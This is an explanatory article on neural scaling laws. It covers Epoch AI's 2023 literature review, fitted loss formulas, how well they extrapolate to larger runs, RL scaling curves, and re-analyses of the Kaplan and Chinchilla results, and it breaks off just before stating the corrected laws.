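# Epoch AI's scaling laws literature review and the reliability of scaling forecasts

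## What the 2023 review collected and concluded

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on many examples. Networks with more parameters, trained on more examples, generally make fewer errors. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of past training runs, that relates a model's performance to the size of its run. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build and how much data to train it on. Forecasters use them to estimate how well future models will perform.

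On 26 January 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning, published Pablo Villalobos's *Scaling laws literature review*. This short guide summarizes the main findings and links to a table of known scaling laws and a set of paper summaries. It covers papers from 2015 onward that report an empirical scaling law, propose a better formula or fitting method, offer a theory of scaling, or relate scaling to lower-level properties of models. The bibliography lists 28 works, including a 1992 physics paper as background. The works cover language models, machine translation, image recognition, speech, recommendation systems, board games and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs improve by playing one another.

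### Loss, size and the joint law

Training works by reducing an error score called the loss, which researchers measure on data the model has not seen. A language model's loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next.

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens for language models. C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). C grows with both N and D because every token passes through the network.

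In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. On a graph with two logarithmic axes it is a straight line, and the scaling exponent sets the slope. Loss cannot follow such a line forever, since some error would remain even with unlimited parameters and data: no amount of reading lets anyone predict the next word of every sentence. That remainder is the irreducible loss, E. Everything above it is excess loss, the part that scaling can remove. The formula at the centre of the review puts these pieces together:

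$$L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E$$

L is the loss, and researchers estimate A, B, a, b and E from measured runs. The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by finite data. If only the data grows, the loss levels off at E plus the term with N, so a developer has to increase both model size and data to keep improving.

Suppose the model is so large that only data matters, and b is 0.1. Ten times the data multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of 21%. Halving the excess loss takes 2^10, or roughly 1,000, times as much data.

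### The history up to 2022

Learning theorists had often derived power laws in which error falls as data grows, with an exponent of 1 or 1/2. Villalobos dates the modern field from the discovery that real networks improve more slowly than that. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models at Baidu on slices of each dataset, roughly doubling the slice each time, and looked for the best model size at every step. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time. Error fell as a power law in all four domains they tried, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. The last column below converts each exponent into the data needed to halve the error. This generously assumes that the power law continues and the error never reaches a floor.

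| Task in Hestness and colleagues | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |
| Language modelling, by character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translation, German to English | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image classification | 0.309 | about 9 times |

Better architectures and optimizers lowered the line but barely changed its slope. For instance, two quite different kinds of word model had nearly the same exponent.

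Hestness and colleagues also drew the learning curve shown at the start of the review, which has three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this lasted until the model had about 25 pictures per category. The loss then follows a power law until it flattens out at the irreducible loss, which includes the effect of mistakes in the labels. The curve was a sketch, and the Baidu group had seen the final plateau only on toy problems. When their language models departed from the power law on larger datasets, they searched harder for good training settings, which usually closed a good part of the gap. That is sensible engineering, but it means they were partly using the power law they reported to guide their tuning.

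The joint law came two years later, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019). Rosenfeld and colleagues varied model size and data size together on six image and three text datasets, keeping all other training settings fixed. To test extrapolation on ImageNet and the text collection WikiText-103, they fitted the law to models with up to a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted performance at larger scales. The mean and spread of the relative errors both stayed under 5%. The joint law has no guessing region, so they wrapped it in another function to add one. They described that choice as a matter of convenience and did not claim to have found the true underlying formula.

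Villalobos describes the next two years as a period of expansion. Tom Henighan and colleagues found scaling laws for more kinds of data, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues tested them at much larger scales. Others proposed theories of the exponents or studied transfer, the use of a model on tasks other than the one it trained on. Several results in 2022 then made the laws look less universal. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that Kaplan's group had recommended a poor balance between model size and data. Ethan Caballero and colleagues found that it is hard to tell from small-scale results where a trend will break. The other two results concern choices that the joint law leaves out, namely which examples go into D and which task the model trains on.

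### Choosing the data and changing the objective

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that when scaling exponents are small, cutting an error rate from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data. They suspected that most of the additional examples are redundant, and worked out the effect of discarding those before training. Their mathematical analysis covers the perceptron, a very simple network that draws one dividing line between two classes. A briefly trained "probe" network ranks the examples by difficulty, and those close to its dividing line count as hard.

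Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples makes error drop exponentially at first, but the error then returns to the old power law. If the share shrinks as the pool of examples grows, the exponential fall continues, so each equal addition of examples cuts the error by the same factor. With a small pool, it is better to keep the easy examples. Sorscher's group saw the predicted improvement over a power law in image classifiers on three datasets. Using their own ranking method, which needs little compute, they could drop 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy.

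This depends heavily on the ranking. In the perceptron theory, if the probe's dividing line is 10 degrees off, there is eventually no benefit to keeping less than 24% of the data, and the power law returns. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports that most ranking methods in use do worse than discarding examples at random when 30% of the data or less remains. The exponential scaling is also in the number of examples kept. The pool they come from still has to grow, so pruning saves training compute but does little for anyone who is short of data. Villalobos's one-line summary, that loss can scale exponentially with dataset size, therefore holds only if the ranking is accurate enough and "dataset size" means the number of examples kept.

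Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, changed the training objective but not the data. They started from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters that had been trained to predict each token from the ones before it. They trained it further on 1.3 billion tokens of the same data, which added 0.16% to the compute. In half of the new exercises, the model continued a passage whose opening it could read in both directions, and in the rest it filled in missing stretches of text. The resulting model beat the original on 21 of 26 language tasks. A version that had used about 1,075 zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10^21 operations) roughly matched the original PaLM, which had used 2,500.

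The evidence for the saving at full size is thin because the group had the resources for only three checkpoints of the largest model. Some scores also fell, including one on a test of logical sequences, which dropped from 92.3 to 86.5. Still, a curve fitted to PaLM's task scores would have badly understated what the same compute plus five more days on 512 chips could achieve. A scaling law describes one way of training, so a forecast based on it can be too low if someone finds a better one.

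### Images and board games

Outside language, image recognition provides a good look at both ends of the curve. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained image classifiers with between 5 million and 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion pictures. The classifiers used the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Error on ImageNet followed a power law in compute over more than two orders of magnitude and bent away from it on either side. The smallest models did better than the line, because even a program that always names the commonest category is sometimes right. The largest fell short of it and appeared to be heading for an error above zero. The group's formula has one added constant for each bend:

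$$error = a(C + s)^{-b} + c$$

Here s adjusts the fit at the low end and c is the floor. So the plateau that the Baidu group could only sketch appeared on a real task, at least in this measure. The best model reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. Weeks after the review appeared, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) described a model of the same type that was more than five times the size of the largest earlier dense one.

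Games have no natural loss to plot, so researchers use Elo ratings, the chess system in which the gap between two players' ratings gives each one's odds of winning. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, using AlphaZero, which learns entirely by self-play. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Each step up in board size, from 3×3 to 9×9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also fitted the curves to small boards alone, and they predicted the results on larger boards, with the error shrinking quickly as more board sizes were included in the fit. Few other scaling studies have tried to extrapolate from easier problems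 to harder ones.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, showed that when Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute or model size, playing strength follows a power law. They define strength so that a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, which makes Elo a logarithm of strength. In both Connect Four and Pentago, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, and as model size to the power 0.88 in one game and 0.87 in the other. The exponents for the two games are almost the same, but Jones's results for Hex convert to a compute exponent of about 1.3, and they could not explain the difference. At 0.55, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about 59% of games, and a higher exponent would give it a larger share. Neumann and Gros also found that a network's loss on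 positions labelled by a game-solving program was a poor guide to how its playing strength would scale, so a smooth scaling law for one measure of performance need not hold for another.

### Why the exponent might depend on the data

If theory could supply the exponent, forecasters would not have to estimate it from past training runs. Villalobos found two papers the most convincing on this question, and they share one idea. A photograph has as many raw dimensions as it has pixel values, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways, so they lie on a lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, of dimension d inside the space of all possible images.

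*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) supposes that a network divides the data manifold into small cells and fits a simple function in each.

- N parameters pay for about N cells, so each cell has a width of about $N^{-1/d}$.
- Many networks are made of straight-line pieces. The gap between a smooth curve and a straight line across a cell grows with the square of the cell's width.
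- The usual losses grow with the square of that gap, hence with the fourth power of the width.

The loss therefore falls as $N^{-4/d}$, which is $N^{-0.1}$ when d is 40. Halving the width of every cell would then take 2^40 (about a trillion) times as many parameters and would cut the excess loss by a factor of 16. High-dimensional data makes improvement slow and makes the power law last over many orders of magnitude.

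*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data, since the distance from a new example to the nearest training example also shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$. It distinguished this from the case where a model is small relative to its data. In that case, the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1 as data is added, whatever the data is like.

Villalobos wrote that the two papers establish the inverse relation both in theory and by experiment. The experimental evidence is strongest on artificial problems, where a random network generates the answers, the researchers can set d themselves, and the 4/d rule fits closely. For GPT-type language models, the known exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This does not refute them, since they had argued that 4/d is strictly a lower bound on the exponent,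 but such a loose bound is not much use for prediction. Bahri and colleagues called the relation "less clear" on standard image datasets. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) adds a simple example in which the scaling departs from the rule.

When Villalobos was writing the review, the exponents for language models had been measured but not derived from theory. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reported that still no existing theory predicted the exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text. Its own theory predicts the data exponent from how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. With no adjustable constants, the theory closely matched models the team trained from scratch on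 two text collections, TinyStories and WikiText.

### The two takeaways

Villalobos's first takeaway is that a plain power law describes the middle of the curve well but misses the transitions to guessing at one end and to the plateau at the other. To capture those transitions, Villalobos preferred two more flexible formulas, M4 and BNSL ("broken neural scaling laws"), but noted that BNSL has many more parameters to fit.

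The other takeaway, about transfer, is more cautious. Upstream performance is performance on the training objective, and downstream performance is performance on other tasks, such as benchmarks. Villalobos concluded that upstream loss scales predictably across a vast range of tasks, largely regardless of architecture and training settings, with exceptions such as the learning rate schedule. No simple universal law covers transfer. Upstream loss is a reasonable guide to downstream results when the two tasks are similar, but architecture and settings matter a great deal when the tasks differ a lot. In a later survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) similarly concluded that the laws do not always generalize across architectures and training strategies.

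These conclusions do not establish how similar two tasks must be before upstream loss becomes a usable guide, or how far a curve can be trusted beyond the last measured run. The second gap matters to forecasters because of Caballero's finding about trend breaks, which Villalobos also reports.

A survey of this kind is good evidence that a pattern is widespread. Groups using different code and data have found power laws in speech, translation, photographs and Hex, and they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. But a paper could qualify for the collection by reporting a scaling law, and a team that looks for one and finds no clear pattern has less to publish, so negative results are probably underrepresented. Collecting published fits also doesn't verify them. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) examined 51 papers on scaling laws, of which 45 quantified a law, 28 described how they fitted the curve,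 and 19 provided their analysis code. Verifying a published exponent requires the original data points, while a forecast has to be tested against a training run that wasn't used in the fit.

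## Do fitted curves predict larger training runs?

Forecasters need to extrapolate to scales larger than any in the fit, and a curve that interpolates well between measured points can still extrapolate badly. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) complained that most researchers reported whichever constants fitted best and rarely checked them on larger runs. They checked four formulas, labelled M1 to M4, against larger runs on image classification, translation and language tasks.

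### From M1 to M4

In the table, y is the error and x is the scale, such as the number of training examples. E is the error floor, and G is the error from random guessing. Researchers estimate the other constants from measured runs.

| Name | Formula | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | $y = \beta x^{-c}$ | A pure power law with no floor |
| M2 | $y = E + \beta x^{-c}$ | A power law that levels off at E |
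| M3 | $y = \beta(1/x + \gamma)^{c}$ | A curve that levels off at $\beta\gamma^c$, with the last of the excess shrinking in proportion to 1/x |
| M4 | $(y - E)/(G - y)^{\alpha} = \beta x^{-c}$ | A guessing stretch, then a power law, then a floor |

M1 becomes inaccurate once the floor starts to matter. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows this with Pythia, a family of open language models, on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A power law fitted to the smaller models underpredicted the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats (the usual unit of language-model loss). Adding a floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22% to 6%, and from 22% to 10% for a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data.

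As x shrinks, M2's predicted error grows without limit, whereas a real model at worst does about as badly as guessing. If some of the measured runs are barely better than guessing, fitting M2 to them distorts its slope and floor, which makes the forecast inaccurate.

M4 avoids this through its denominator. When x is small, the right side of the equation is huge, and the left side can match it only if G − y is close to zero, so the curve flattens out at the guessing level. When x is large, y is close to E and the denominator barely changes, leaving an ordinary power law with a floor. The constant α sets how strongly the curve sticks to the guessing level. When α = 0, M4 is the same as M2.

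Alabdulmohsin's group tested this on a two-class toy problem, flipping 20% of the labels at random so they knew the lowest achievable error exactly. M2 was accurate only when all the data followed the power law, while M4 worked in every case they tried. On 72 real image-classification tasks, M4 extrapolated best of the four more than 70% of the time. On language-model loss, M2 did about as well as M4 because the curves were already following a power law.

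### The best fit can give a worse forecast

One of the group's examples shows that the curve that best fits the observed results may not best predict larger training runs. They trained a vision transformer on a large photo collection and measured its error on ImageNet after showing it ten labelled pictures per category. They then fitted M2 to the results for up to 500 million training examples, trying several exponents. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 (the paper writes them with a minus sign) all fitted these results almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for 1 to 2 billion examples.

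Ten times as much data cuts excess loss by 42% if the exponent is 0.24 and by 60% if it is 0.40. Halving the excess takes about 18 times as much data in the first case and less than 6 times in the second.

The curves can agree over the observed range because a different floor makes up for a different exponent. Take two invented curves:

$$y = 0.10 + 0.50x^{-0.24} \qquad y = 0.247 + 0.353x^{-0.40}$$

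Both curves fall from 0.60 at x = 1 to 0.39 at x = 10, and they never differ by more than 0.01 in between. At x = 1,000, the first has fallen to 0.20 and the second only to 0.27. The second curve is steeper but does worse at large x because its floor is much higher, so comparing exponents without also comparing floors is risky.

These tests also cover only short extrapolations. In the main comparisons, the group fitted each curve to the lower half of its range and predicted the upper half, extrapolating by a factor of two. The vision-transformer example extends to between two and four times the fitted data. M4's good record therefore comes mostly from predicting the next doubling.

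### Broken power laws

M1 to M4 all assume that error keeps falling and that it ends up following a single power law. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, dropped both assumptions. Their formula, BNSL, joins several power laws with smooth bends:

$$y = a + b x^{-c_0} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}$$

- a is the value that y approaches at unlimited scale.
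- b sets the height of the curve and c₀ the slope of its first stretch.
- n is the number of breaks.
- dᵢ is the scale at which break number i occurs.
- cᵢ is the change in slope at that break.
- fᵢ sets how gradual the break is, with small values giving a sharp corner.

Well below a break, x/d is small, so the bracket is close to 1 and the first power law continues. Well above it, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f). Raising that to the power −cf gives (x/d)^(−c), which adds c to the slope. A negative c can turn the curve upward, so BNSL can describe double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again. Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six, compared with three for M2.

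In the paper's 2023 version, BNSL gave the best extrapolation on 69.44% of vision tasks and 75% of language tasks. M4 came second on vision, with 13.89%. The tests came from the same benchmark that Alabdulmohsin's group used, so most of them again cover a doubling. Some gains were large. For one big image network on ImageNet, the typical error was about 3% with M4 and 0.7% with BNSL. But on Caltech101, a smaller photo collection, BNSL had the largest error of all five formulas in five of the six tests with MLP-Mixer networks. A curve with more constants can go wrong in more ways, and a simple power law can beat BNSL at predicting benchmark accuracy.

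Caballero and colleagues also show much longer extrapolations, including one to more than 100,000 times the largest scale used in the fit. These are harder to assess because they are selected examples. For GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, they chose tasks where seven model sizes were enough for an accurate forecast, and noted that many other tasks would need considerably more.

### Why a sharp break comes without warning

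A formula that allows for breaks still needs data showing where they are. Suppose the slope changes by c = 0.5 at scale d. The table shows how much the break lowers the excess loss compared with the earlier power law.

| Scale | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| d/10 | less than 0.000001% | 5% |
| d/2 | 0.005% | 18% |
| d | 3% | 29% |
| 2d | 29% | 42% |
| 10d | 68% | 70% |

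Both breaks lead to nearly the same result, but only the gradual one can be detected in advance. The sharp break's effect is 0.005% at half the scale where it occurs, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between repeated training runs.

Caballero's group encountered this limit when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. Although the group averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size, they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past this break. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed points from at least 415 examples, where the break occurs.

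"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" (BNSL) concludes that no existing method can extrapolate beyond a sharp break that lies far enough above the available data. In nearly all of the paper's successful plots, the fitting data includes points around or next to a break. BNSL is useful for tracking a change that has already begun, which is a more limited use than predicting one.

Reporting a range of possible curves is more honest than reporting one, but it does not remove this problem. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, generated artificial scaling curves, some with breaks and some with a temporary rise in error. They trained a transformer to continue these curves. Given the start of a real curve, it outputs probabilities for the rest. This helps when the data are ambiguous. For instance, a flat stretch may mean that a model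 has reached its lowest achievable error, or that it is still guessing and about to improve sharply.

However, the group deliberately left out future breaks for curves that were already falling. They reasoned that almost anything could happen, and that allowing for it would make the forecasts poor and excessively uncertain. That choice is reasonable for getting usable forecasts, but the error bands on these curves will be too narrow if a break is coming.

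### How error grows with distance

Forecasts get less accurate the further they extrapolate, even if the power law still holds. If the exponent is off by δ, then at k times the fitted scale the predicted excess loss is off by a factor of k^δ. An uncertainty of 0.02 in the exponent makes the excess loss uncertain by about 5% after a 10-fold extrapolation, 10% after 100-fold and 20% after 10,000-fold. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that uncertainty about the floor adds to this, since the fit has to estimate the floor, slope and height together.

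An error in a single measurement can also distort a forecast, by an amount that varies greatly with which run is affected. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works out the effect for a power law with a known floor, fitted as a straight line on log-log axes. The forecast error depends on how far the mismeasured run is from the middle of the fitted scales and how far ahead the forecast reaches. With five runs, each twice the size of the one before, measuring the largest run's excess loss 1% too high makes the forecast for a run 16 times larger than that about 1.4% too high. The same error in the middle run would raise the forecast by only 0.2%. The largest run is usually also the most expensive to repeat.

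These percentages refer to excess loss. Most published tests give errors as a share of total loss, which includes the floor, so the errors look smaller.

### Tests at greater distances

Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) ran one of the cleanest tests in *Predict before you train*, because they fitted the law before training the large models. Their transformers classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. They fitted the joint law for parameters and data to 136 runs of up to 3×10¹⁸ FLOP, then predicted the loss of five models that used up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error was 0.66% and the average was 0.26%, even though the large models made about 2.8 passes through their data and the runs used for the fit repeated no examples.

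This is a strong result, but the loss fell only 3.5%, from 0.786 to 0.758, between the smallest and largest of the five models. The law predicted 87% of that improvement, which is a fairer measure of its success than the 0.66%. The fit also did not determine the loss floor, since any value from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. This uncertainty did not hurt the prediction at a hundred times the compute, but it would matter at some larger scale.

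In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested the joint law at Meta on two large sets of language model training runs. Within the fitted range, its average error was about 0.8% on both sets. On runs with more parameters and more data than any in the fit, the error rose to 2.5% on one set and 5.2% on the other.

They traced the problem to the way the law adds separate terms for model size and data. This makes the benefit of extra data the same for a small model as for a large one, but in the measured runs, increasing both together helped more than the sum of the two effects. Their remedy is one extra exponent, k:

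$$L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E$$

When k = 1, the new formula reduces to the joint law. On one set, it cut the error far outside the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%, though this is based on only three runs. On the other set, which had seven such runs, the error barely fell, from 2.5% to 2.3%. Within the fitted range, both formulas had errors below 1%, so a developer who looked only at the quality of the fit would have had little reason to worry about which one to use.

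The choice of performance measure can matter as much as the choice of formula. Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and reward, and outside language models, average scores often change too unevenly to extrapolate. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces them with a version of the Elo rating for single players. This rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the paper reports reliable extrapolation over up to two orders of magnitude.

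### Reinforcement learning on language models

Developers now follow the first stage of language-model training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage. They measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts at held-out maths problems that succeed, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

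$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and C is the compute spent so far. The other three constants describe the run:

- A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply it climbs.

This is M4 in another form. Setting α = 1 and counting successes instead of errors turns one formula into the other.

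In the largest test, Khatri's group fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The results closely followed the prediction. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate was levelling off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When the group left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid's did not change.

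The test was easier than the size of the run suggests. According to the fitted constants, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The forecast therefore covered a rise of at most 0.03 in the pass rate, and the group's own margin of error for the ceiling, based on three repeated runs, is 0.02. In their run with a larger model, the fit also stops late, when about 90% of the gain is complete. These results are good evidence that the ceiling exists and that a sigmoid fitted close to it locates it well. It is much less certain that a sigmoid fitted to the early part of a run can do the same. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably unless the run is long enough to level off.

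The ceiling also belongs to a particular training recipe. Some changes only affect how fast a model approaches it, such as the way training averages its error signal over many answers. Others move the ceiling itself:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Longer answers (about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
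| Larger batches (768 to 2,048 answers per update) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The result in the first row comes from rounding errors. One program generates the answers and another updates the model, and they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so the errors affect what the model learns. Changing the rule that limits how much this ratio can count also moved the ceiling. But once the group had combined their best choices, undoing any one of them changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

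Some recipes never reach a ceiling. One based on the method of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers reached the length limit. The sigmoid has no term for that kind of failure. Khatri and colleagues found that extended runs matched their forecasts for stable recipes, but a forecaster can't always tell beforehand which recipes will be stable.

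In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. They compared the sigmoid with a formula that has no ceiling, in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. Beyond it, a model trained on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. The forecasts worked well for maths problems but less well for coding and planning. Khatri's group had fitted their curves to scores on problems from the same collection as the training data, which are easier to predict.

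## What re-analysis found in published scaling laws

A scaling law can be wrong before anyone extrapolates it if researchers miscounted a quantity, trained some models badly or stopped the fit too early. Re-analysis has found all three problems in the two best-known scaling laws for language models, which describe how to split a compute budget between model size and data.

### Kaplan against Hoffmann

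In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger. Many developers built models this way. For example, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion, were both trained on 300 billion tokens.

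Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Contrary to earlier work, they found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules both have the form N ∝ C^p, where N is the best model size for compute C. Hoffmann's p was about 0.5. Kaplan's was 0.73, which means data D grows as C^0.27 and therefore as N^0.37. *(Mis)Fitting* instead gives Kaplan's rule as D ∝ N^0.74. That exponent belongs to a separate rule in Kaplan's paper, about how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting.

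Hoffmann's group estimated p in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths and picked out the lowest loss at every level of compute (p = 0.50).
- They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes at each (p = 0.49).
- They fitted the joint law to all the final losses and calculated the best split from its constants (p = 0.46).

The third method relies on the approximation C = 6ND. At the best split, moving a little compute from size to data changes nothing, which happens when

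$$a \cdot A/N^a = b \cdot B/D^b$$

It follows that p = b/(a + b), so an error in either exponent changes the recommended model size.

To test their conclusion, the group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large, but it does not establish the exact optimal size, since estimates from the three methods ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

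### Where the gap came from

Hoffmann's group blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's group had used the same long schedule for every model, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs across 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, though Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer report only 16 runs in *(Mis)Fitting*. The last column below shows each version's recommendation for Chinchilla's compute budget.

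| Setup | p | Recommended parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Also lowering the learning rate during each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's group originally found 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to adjust for batch size, the amount of data in each training step.

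The last layer of a language model turns its internal calculations into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan's group left this layer out when they counted compute. The omission understated compute by about 10% for the larger models in Porian's set and about 90% for the smallest, which made the fitted line relating the best model size to compute too steep.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's group fixed it at about 1.6 billion tokens, which for some small models was longer than the optimal training run. These models needed extra data to get through the warmup, so small models trained on a lot of data seemed best for small compute budgets. Porian's group instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

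The fixed batch size caused a similar problem. Each step used about 524,000 tokens, so the small models had compute for only a few hundred steps. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size brought the exponent p to 0.497. Hoffmann's group had the right exponent, but they wrongly attributed the discrepancy with earlier work to lowering the learning rate during training. That had changed p by only 0.03, and the final version did without it.

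Villalobos attributed the new result to better hyperparameters (training settings) and larger scale. Porian's group matched it with models about as small as Kaplan's, so the larger scale was not essential. Their tuning could have favoured Hoffmann's answer, because they chose the settings using runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann recommended. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, and the same settings gave 0.518 on a second dataset they had not used for tuning.

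Kaplan's method led to a recommended model size about 40 times too large, and the quality of its fit would not have revealed the error. On a scale where 1 is a perfect straight line, Kaplan's method scored 0.999 and the fully corrected version scored 0.997.

### Epoch's replication

Hoffmann's third method also had a problem. The group reported an 80% interval for p of 0.454 to 0.455, which is remarkably narrow and excludes their other two estimates. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to replicate the fit at Epoch AI. They did not have the original results, so they recovered them from a figure in which each dot represents one model:

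1. They converted the figure into a format that lists the position and colour of every dot.
2. The position gave them the model's size and compute, and therefore its number of tokens. The colour gave them its loss, to within about 0.01.
3. From the resulting 245 models, they set aside five that had unusually high losses and very few tokens per parameter.
4. They fitted the same joint law to the other 240, following Hoffmann's procedure.

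The new curve fitted 90% of the models better than the published curve did. It gave p = 0.51, in line with Hoffmann's first two methods, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than Hoffmann's. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would need about 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, roughly 600,000 in total. Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500.

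Besiroglu and colleagues later identified two causes, the first of which was rounding. Hoffmann's paper gives b as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, rounding b makes the data term 13% too large. Using the unrounded constants closes about 87% of the gap in fit.

The second cause was that the program fitting the constants stopped before it reached the best values. Hoffmann's group had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers triggered the program's stopping rule too soon. The program also stopped early when the group estimated uncertainty by refitting the law to random samples of the runs. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so the confidence intervals were far too narrow. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors, confirmed this.

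The two laws, with unrounded constants, are:

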